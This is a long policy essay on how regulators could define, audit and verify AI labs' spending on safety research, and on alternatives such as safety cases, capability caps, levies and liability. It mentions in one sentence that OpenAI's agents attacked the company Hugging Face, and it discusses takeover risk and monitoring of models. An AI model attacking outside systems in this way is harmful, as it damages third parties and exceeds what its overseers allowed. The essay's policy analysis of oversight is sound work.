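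Money paid to outsiders is easiest to verify because the recipient also has a record of it. Staff time is hardest to verify because people fill in time records from memory and usually know which answer their employer would like. But a law that ignored staff time would neglect research that needs many people and few chips. Recording time in half-days would probably be enough, since more precise entries would be guesses anyway.

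The records are more useful together, and an auditor can compare them if the lab gives each project a number before it begins and puts that number on every invoice, time record and computing job. A project with 40,000 chip-hours and no staff time might be the work of AI agents, or it might be an old test that someone left running. Ten researchers who use no compute for six months may be doing theory, or they may have moved to another team.

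Regulators should also check how a record made for one rule affects another rule. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, proposes seven principles for such accounts, partly to avoid discouraging companies from reducing risk. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on security and evaluation toward the size threshold for audits, so a company just below the threshold could stay there by testing its models less. The problem is small at a threshold of $1 billion over three years, but it would be larger if a legislature copied the measure with a lower threshold.

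### Rulings, appeals and signatures

A lab could avoid many disputes by describing a mixed project to the regulator before starting it and asking for a ruling on which part of the cost counts. The ruling would hold as long as the lab did the work it had described. Because labs could ask in advance, a company that spent $300 million on "alignment" without asking would find it harder to argue later that the definition was unclear and it had read the law differently.

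Rulings have to be quick, or researchers will drop their projects or start them without a ruling. The regulator could be given a deadline of 30 days, and a minimum project size of perhaps $10 million would keep the number of rulings manageable. The regulator should publish a summary of each ruling so that every lab gets the same answer.

A lab that disagrees with its auditor needs a way to appeal, or it will be tempted to look for a different auditor. The regulator or an expert panel could decide the appeal. Until then, the lab should report the disputed amount on a separate line and not count it towards a minimum. That line would show readers how much of the spending was disputed, even if the lab eventually won.

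Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, the lead auditor must sign the audit results. For a safety share, the lab's chief executive and head of safety research should sign too. The head of safety research is more likely than anyone in the finance department to know whether an alignment project was really about alignment.

A signature deters little if the penalty is small. The FRONTIER Act would forbid developers to make knowingly false statements in the reports they publish with new models, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. With a vague definition of safety work, a lab could nearly always claim that exemption. The bill allows fines of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation, so a year-long violation could cost $365 million. That is far more than California's law would allow, but less than half of the $800 million that the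 invented lab saves by relabelling.

### When the lab pays the auditor

The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose and pay their own auditors. To limit the resulting conflict of interest, it would ban other financial ties between the two and forbid payment that depends on the findings. But a developer could still hire a more agreeable auditor the next year. With only a handful of frontier developers, an audit firm that loses one client might lose a fifth of its market.

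The bill is stricter with the labs it classes as very large, which would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, expects these organisations to compete by building a record of good work. He argues that no developer would want one that was known to be slow or incompetent, or that charged more. But a slow, expensive verifier may also be more thorough. In comments that Mowshowitz collected, Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, fears that without licences auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

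King's answer is that a verifier can lose its licence for biased or shoddy work. Under the bill, it could also lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had reported the weakness and the lab had failed to fix it. This strong incentive would work less well for a spending figure, because no visible accident would reveal a false safety share the way one might reveal a dangerous model. The regulator would have to look for errors by repeating some of the audits itself.

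It could also weaken the lab's influence over the auditor by assigning the auditor, paying for the audits from a levy on all labs, and fixing the appointment for several years. A lab could not then replace an auditor who disqualified a project.

### Do the bills reach spending?

Legislators and labs have proposed several kinds of outside checks, but nearly all of them concern risk, not spending.

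| Measure | Who checks | What they check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | An auditor the lab hires | Whether the lab follows its own published safety plan | Before two House committees |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | A licensed verifier | Whether the plan and safeguards are adequate | Before two House committees |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Independent evaluators, with no government licence | Models and the risks they pose | A draft that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers |
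| Becker's California proposal | Not yet specified | Safety research as a share of all research | No public text |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | METR and others | Risks and safeguards | Started in October 2026 |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire | Alignment and safeguards | Agreements signed in November 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act could still cover spending indirectly. If a large developer's safety plan said that a quarter of its compute would go to safety research, its auditor would have to check whether it did. The licensed verifiers would have access to any records reasonably necessary for judging risk, and would report at least every six months, sending their findings to the government and the developer at the same time. A verifier could ask for compute logs, though the developer might reply that they weren't necessary for judging risk.

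The bill could also interfere with a spending audit. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that states could not impose new obligations on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or verification for catastrophic risk. It names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of state laws the clause targets. If Becker's proposal became law, a court might uphold its minimum for safety research but strike down the verification, leaving nobody able to check whether developers in California met the minimum.

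The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* says Anthropic's draft covers testing, disclosure and regular reviews by independent evaluators, but describes no provisions on spending. Bullock thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act by having auditors work continuously and giving them better access to information, both of which would matter for checking a safety share. The draft was weaker in leaving out licences, and critics objected that it would override more state law.

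### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR had begun this work and that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received equipment and workspace at Anthropic, though Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

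OpenAI's four assessors have narrower tasks. METR, for example, will look at alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI offers the assessors source code, training data and conversations with the researchers responsible, depending on what each assessment needs.

None of these evaluators has the job of checking how a lab divides its compute. They would be well placed to do it, because someone who can read a project's code and talk to its team can judge what the project is for, which is the hardest part of VCAD. But the limits on their access would hamper a spending audit more than a test of a model. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale,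 pointing out that no assessor can see OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases the company also approves the members of the assessment teams.

An auditor looking for relabelled work needs to talk to people the lab didn't choose and to read employees' messages, which an evaluator doesn't need to test a model. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a response to a later essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Mowshowitz argues that neither lab has delivered the full access it promised, partly because protecting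 intellectual property makes such access expensive and annoying.

Time also limits what auditors can check. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the output of these analysis agents was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Analyzing a year of job logs from a frontier lab would be a much larger task. Auditors will need AI to sort the logs, as Larsen and Dean assume, but they should check a random sample of the AI's decisions by hand and publish how often it was wrong.

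### Trade secrets and security

The most serious objection to these audits is that they would reveal what a lab is working on. Anthropic lists compute and training information among the commercially sensitive details it can't publish. A competitor that saw capability research jump from 40 to 60 percent of a lab's compute in two weeks could guess that a large training run had begun.

The public doesn't need figures that detailed. The lab could give the auditor everything every two weeks and publish rounded yearly shares a few months late. Labs have also shown they can release more than they usually do. Anthropic published its own estimate of 6 percent for one week of July. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, had improved over time, and called on others to do the same. Perplexity trends arguably tell competitors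 more about a lab's progress than a safety share would.

A study METR published in November suggests how a confidential audit might work. Anthropic gave METR test scores of unreleased models and internal estimates of progress, and let it interview researchers. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

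Redaction should do less harm to a compute audit than to an explanation of why Anthropic has sped up, which depends on details that Anthropic removed. To learn Anthropic's safety share, a reader needs the number, the method and the auditor's opinion, but not the design of any experiment. The descriptions of sampled projects would also be less useful to competitors than McCandlish's roadmap, because they leave out capability research.

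Labs would still have a reason to redact too much. The FRONTIER Act has a sensible rule for the documents it makes developers publish. A developer may remove trade secrets, but must describe and justify what it removed, keep the original for at least five years, and send a complete copy to the Commerce Department. The Act also lets a developer make auditors work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. Banning notes would be a mistake for an audit that compares thousands of jobs, and the auditors should be able to keep working papers, even if the papers have to stay in the building.

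The security objection is stronger, because a database that links every job to its code, data and owner would help a thief find what to steal, and each outside auditor is another person with access to it. But a lab already needs much of this information to schedule jobs and find faults, so the extra risk comes mainly from collecting it in one place and giving outsiders access. To limit that risk, auditors can work on the lab's own computers, with read-only access to the logs, and open the code only for the projects in their sample. They don't need the models' weights, and they seldom need to read what customers wrote, since the log records whether the lab used it for training.

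## Should the law count safety spending at all?

Even a perfect audit would show only what a lab spent on safety, and a lab can spend a great deal without making its models much safer. Legislators could instead judge the models, limit capability research, tax the labs to pay for outside research, or rely on courts and insurers. Each approach avoids part of the problem of defining safety work, but with most, the problem comes up again in another part of the law. Counting spending is easiest to justify for long-term research, which most alternatives neglect.

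### The case for counting spending

A regulator can see what a lab spends on safety before anything goes wrong. AI Futures Project argues that judging companies after an accident doesn't work when a single failure is irreversible. If a lab halves its safety team, the cut appears in its next report, perhaps years before the cut contributes to an accident.

Spending is also easier to compare than safety, provided that every lab uses the same definition. A spending minimum applies equally to all frontier companies, so an official who dislikes one of them can't easily use the rule against that company. AI Futures Project thinks a rule based on judgements of risk is more open to such abuse.

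Requiring labs to spend a steady minimum on safety also builds research capacity. A lab that needs fifty more alignment researchers in 2028 can't hire them all that year, because few people have the training. A steady minimum gives labs a reason to hire early and students a reason to enter the field. A rule about the safety of one particular model does less to encourage research that may take five years to produce anything useful.

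### The case against it

Spending is a poor indicator of results. Economists who studied India's spending rule could add up the money spent but did not measure whether schools or health improved, and a safety regulator would have even less to measure.

If the law counted safety spending, efficient labs would look worse than wasteful ones. Suppose one lab designs its agents so that people can easily follow their reasoning, and another builds agents that are hard to understand and then spends $200 million a year monitoring them. The second lab would report far more safety spending, although the first may be safer.

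A legal definition could also tie a young field to its current methods. Labs now rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to stop at a common capability limit until they reach a milestone such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. If a law listed today's monitors as qualifying safety work, labs would have a reason to keep paying for them after researchers found something better.

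### What more safety compute might buy

Gan's model shows what a larger safety share could achieve if the compute really went to safety research. In the model, a single lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate coding to when it outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with compute doubling every six months.

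The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the risk builds up with every month spent at a given level of capability. The rest comes from each step to a higher level, however slowly the lab takes it. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both parts:

monthly risk = (risk from time + risk from progress) × e^(−S).

If H is the sum of these risks over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan's starting probability of 75 percent, taken from an example by AI Futures Project, corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Halving H would reduce the probability to 50 percent.

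More safety compute brings diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of what the lab learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, because staff also learn from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The regulator in the model can take away up to 11.5 percent of the services customers would have received during the period, and cannot delay any level of capability by more than a year. The table shows some of the rules Gan tested within those limits.

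| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant share, taken from customers | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Constant share, taken from capability research | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |
| Two stages, taken from customers | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |

These percentages are scenario results, not forecasts. If the starting probability is 25 percent instead of 75, the best rule that takes compute only from customers lowers it to 14 percent.

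The main question in the paper is whether compute for extra safety research should come from capability research or from customers. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, so each point of compute taken from it cuts risk by 25 percent more than a point taken from customers. But it also delays when the lab no longer needs capability research and can use those chips to serve customers. If customers could use all of them at once, the delay would outweigh the extra cut in risk, and the compute should come from customers. If they couldn't use any, it should come from capability research, as in the third row of the table. The two options are equally good when customers can use 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after the period ends.

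The answer also depends on how the lab already divides its compute. If capability research takes more than 64 percent, slowing it causes so little delay that the extra safety compute should come from there, however much compute customers can use. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that the extra safety compute should come from capability research, though not all of that 73 percent was research. Gan also infers from the prospectus that Anthropic values compute for research more than the revenue it would earn from customers. If so, a simple minimum for safety research might lead the company to take the compute from customers, and a law meant to take it from capability research would have to limit that research as well.

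The two-stage rule does better than a constant share because knowledge gained early reduces every later risk, and because customers lose less early on, when compute is scarcer and models are weaker. Several proposals would instead require more later. AI Futures Project would raise its floor over time, and ptd's 25 percent share would apply only once models were much stronger. AI Futures Project argues that extra time is more valuable later, when AI systems can help with safety research. In Gan's model, that could reverse the result only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the period. So the disagreement is partly about how much of today's research will still be useful for much stronger models.

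Gan compares 13 versions of the technology and finds that a regulator loses little by fixing a constant share in advance, unless safety work also advances capability. In the ten versions without this spillover, the chosen rule leaves the probability of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points higher than the best comparable rule an informed regulator would pick. With a spillover, the gap reaches 5.9 points in the main case, because capability arrives sooner and customers lose less, so an informed regulator could require more safety research within the same limits. Knowing in advance whether there is a spillover would close the gap completely, but knowing whether safety research is unproductive wouldn't narrow it at all.

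A regulator can't use the model to tell which projects have a spillover. Gan assumes that the regulator can see and enforce the split and that the lab has no aims of its own, so nobody in the model relabels anything. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the period. If the danger continues, the probability of catastrophe is still 99 percent under the rule chosen in the main case.

### Judging safety instead of spending

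A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptably low. Companies in aviation and nuclear power already write them. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines ask labs to document their technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour before continuing frontier training. For now, OpenAI is asking for something weaker than full safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star" because new and unexpected behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation.

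AI Futures Project describes how a regulator could turn such arguments into a limit. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the risk from a company's operations over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require it to stay below a maximum. In its example, an unrestricted race carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and the rule reduces it to around 40 percent. With three companies, that allows each company about 1 percent risk a month. US aviation regulators, by comparison, allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

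Under such a rule, assessors consider only the risk that remains, so nobody has to decide whether a training run was safety work or how to classify work that also serves other purposes. A lab gets credit for using a safer but less efficient algorithm, or for withdrawing a model that misbehaves, even though neither would show up clearly in its safety spending.

The difficulty moves from defining safety work to deciding what is safe enough. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk every month, their combined risk reaches 40 percent after about 17 months. If the assessors are wrong and the true monthly figure is 3 percent, the combined risk over the same period is about 79 percent. Nobody can yet reliably tell a 1 percent monthly risk from a 3 percent one, and the companies would press the assessors to choose the lower figure.

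A regulator could avoid estimating probabilities by setting capability thresholds. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes that labs demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first one, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI's models have gone from about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) to below 0.8 on a logarithmic perplexity scale, where lower is better, and that OpenAI expects further major new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

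This would give regulators only a weak measure to watch. Pachocki acknowledges that developers test on different data and that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from tests on its internal code, and that the company leaves open who would enforce the limits.

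Safety cases also do little to encourage exploratory research. AI Futures Project expects them to keep near-term risk low but doubts that they would reward work on problems that are years away. A lab could pass every assessment with existing techniques and have no replacements ready when those techniques stopped working.

### Capping capability compute

A cap on capability research lets the law define only that category and leave everything else alone. Larsen and Dean's rough estimate that a 15 percent cap would gain a year assumes that the cap starts in January 2027. The cut would be severe, since capability research starts at 66 percent in their example lab and would still be at 20 percent after the reallocation they illustrate.

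Under Gan's formula for research speed, cutting capability research from 66 to 15 percent of a lab's compute would delay the lab by about nine months if it would otherwise have taken 18. Compute also has diminishing returns in capability research, so a lab with less than a quarter of the chips still works at almost half the speed. The two estimates are not independent, because Gan took the 18 months from AI Futures Project, which published Larsen and Dean's plan.

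Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too little time to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to prepare a more durable policy, such as an international agreement. AI Futures Project also points out that a constant percentage gains most of its time while capabilities are relatively low and the danger is smaller.

Under the cap, a lab doesn't have to prove that an activity is safety work, only that it doesn't improve capability. But most safety research probably improves capability to some extent, so the same disputes would arise over what counts as capability work. The cap also doesn't require any safety research. A lab could comply by moving all the freed chips to serving customers, which is where most of them go in Larsen and Dean's example.

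Another kind of limit applies to the models that labs use for research. Amodei (2026) includes such a limit in his proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that labs might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors. AI Futures Project suggests nine months. A waiting period doesn't require accounts of spending or compute, because an auditor only has to check which model did the work and when its training ended.

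Even if the law doesn't count safety spending, it would still have to define safety work if it exempted that work from another rule. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait before using a new model, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is not a strong source, says the company exempts safety work. If a law did the same, a lab could call its work "alignment" and start using its newest model the day training finished. Without an exemption, though, safety researchers would have to use older models than the ones they were trying to make safe. AI Futures Project would like exemptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

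### Moving resources after a threshold

Limits could also wait until there is stronger evidence of danger. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the government offer incentives to move chips and staff elsewhere only after automated AI research passes a threshold of severe risk.

One advantage of the rule is that people who disagree about the future can agree on it, because someone who doubts that AI will ever automate its own development should expect the threshold never to matter. Fist and colleagues also want any measure to be worthwhile even if the risks turn out to be small, and not to put cautious labs at a disadvantage.

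The definition of safety work matters more for some incentives than for others. A charge on risky research would need only a definition of that research. A subsidy for safety research would also need a definition of safety work, and it would have to be broad, because Fist and colleagues include research that helps society withstand the effects of AI in the category. A project to find and repair flaws in hospital software could then qualify, and so perhaps could training a hacking model to find them.

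Someone would also have to detect when a lab passed the threshold. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide their compute but oppose legally requiring it. They would rely partly on staff placed inside the labs by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. That could work for a handful of companies, but a lab close to the threshold would have little reason to publish its figures voluntarily.

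### A levy and an outside funder

Government could take money from the labs and let someone else choose the research. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. A levy on chips, or on the hours they run, would be fairly easy to collect because it would apply whatever the chips were doing. A lab couldn't reduce its bill by relabelling capability work, unless the law gave a discount for safety research.

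Even a small levy would raise a lot of money by the standards of public research. A 1 percent levy on Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in the first half of 2026 would have raised about $90 million. Fist and colleagues ask for at least $84 million a year for all of CAISI. Anthropic's levy would have to be about 4 percent to match the $350 million to $400 million it probably spent on safety research compute in those six months.

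Under a levy, the funder decides what counts as safety work, and it is better placed to do so. It compares proposals before spending anything, can reject vague ones, and earns nothing by calling a project safety work. Its mistakes would still matter, since researchers learn to describe their work in whatever terms attract grants. But the loss from a mistake is limited to the grant, while a bad definition in a spending floor can excuse a lab from most of its obligation.

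The weakness is that university researchers can't study unreleased models or change how labs train them, and some of the most urgent questions concern those models. The funder could pay for work inside the labs, much as Fist and colleagues suggest that CAISI subsidise compute for alignment teams. It would then have to check that the subsidy wasn't replacing money a lab would have spent anyway. A lab might also cut its own safety research on the grounds that it had already paid the levy.

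### Liability and insurance

Liability doesn't require a list of approved activities. If a lab has to pay for the harm its models cause, it has a reason to prevent that harm in the cheapest way. Insurance turns the same incentive into a yearly premium. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a model causes $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million a year, so a safeguard that halves the chance is worth $5 million a year to whoever bears the loss, whether or not it also improves the product.

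Amodei's plan would keep this incentive alongside new safety rules. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed the rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A lab that knew of a danger the rules didn't cover would therefore still have a reason to deal with it.

Liability works worst for the largest harms. A company can't pay more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost twice its value or fifty times. Insurers set prices from past claims, and there are none for an AI system that escapes human control. If such a system caused a permanent catastrophe, courts might no longer exist to enforce liability.

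Liability also leaves exploratory research underfunded because the lab that pays for it gets only part of the benefit, which is also why governments subsidise research in general. Suppose a $60 million project would reduce expected losses by $20 million at each of five labs. The project is worth $100 million to them together, but no single lab will pay $60 million to save $20 million. Publishing the results, which is best for safety, gives competitors the full benefit free. An insurer faces the same problem if its rivals can use the findings, though one that covered the whole industry could fund the project and keep the savings.

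Even if the law doesn't count safety spending, insurers and courts may still end up defining safety work. An insurer that can't estimate a risk directly may offer a discount to labs that adopt safeguards from an approved list, and a court may ask whether a lab took the precautions that are normal in the industry. Both would be using something like a closed list. The insurer's list would at least be easier to correct than a statute, because the insurer would lose money if it chose the wrong safeguards.

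### "Appropriate" resources

A law could require each lab to devote appropriate resources to managing severe risks, without setting a number. This suits different kinds of labs, since one may need more chips and another more people. Without a required percentage, a lab that would spend more has no official minimum to cut back to, and an efficient lab doesn't have to invent projects to meet a quota.

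The drawback is that nearly every lab will say its resources are appropriate. In India, where companies could explain why they had spent too little, many gave poor excuses and faced almost no penalty. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement six companies signed in September 2026, also sets no figure for safety resources. It provides for internal controls, independent auditors and a board committee, but as Gan points out, it sets aside no compute for safety research.

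The word "appropriate" would leave the regulator to settle the definition case by case. That is manageable if the regulator starts with specific failures rather than total spending. It could ask whether anyone reviewed the alerts from a lab's monitoring system, whether evaluators had enough time before a release, and which safety experiments the lab postponed for lack of chips. Former members of OpenAI's superalignment team said the team was repeatedly refused extra compute. Those refusals would have been better evidence of inadequate resources than any percentage.
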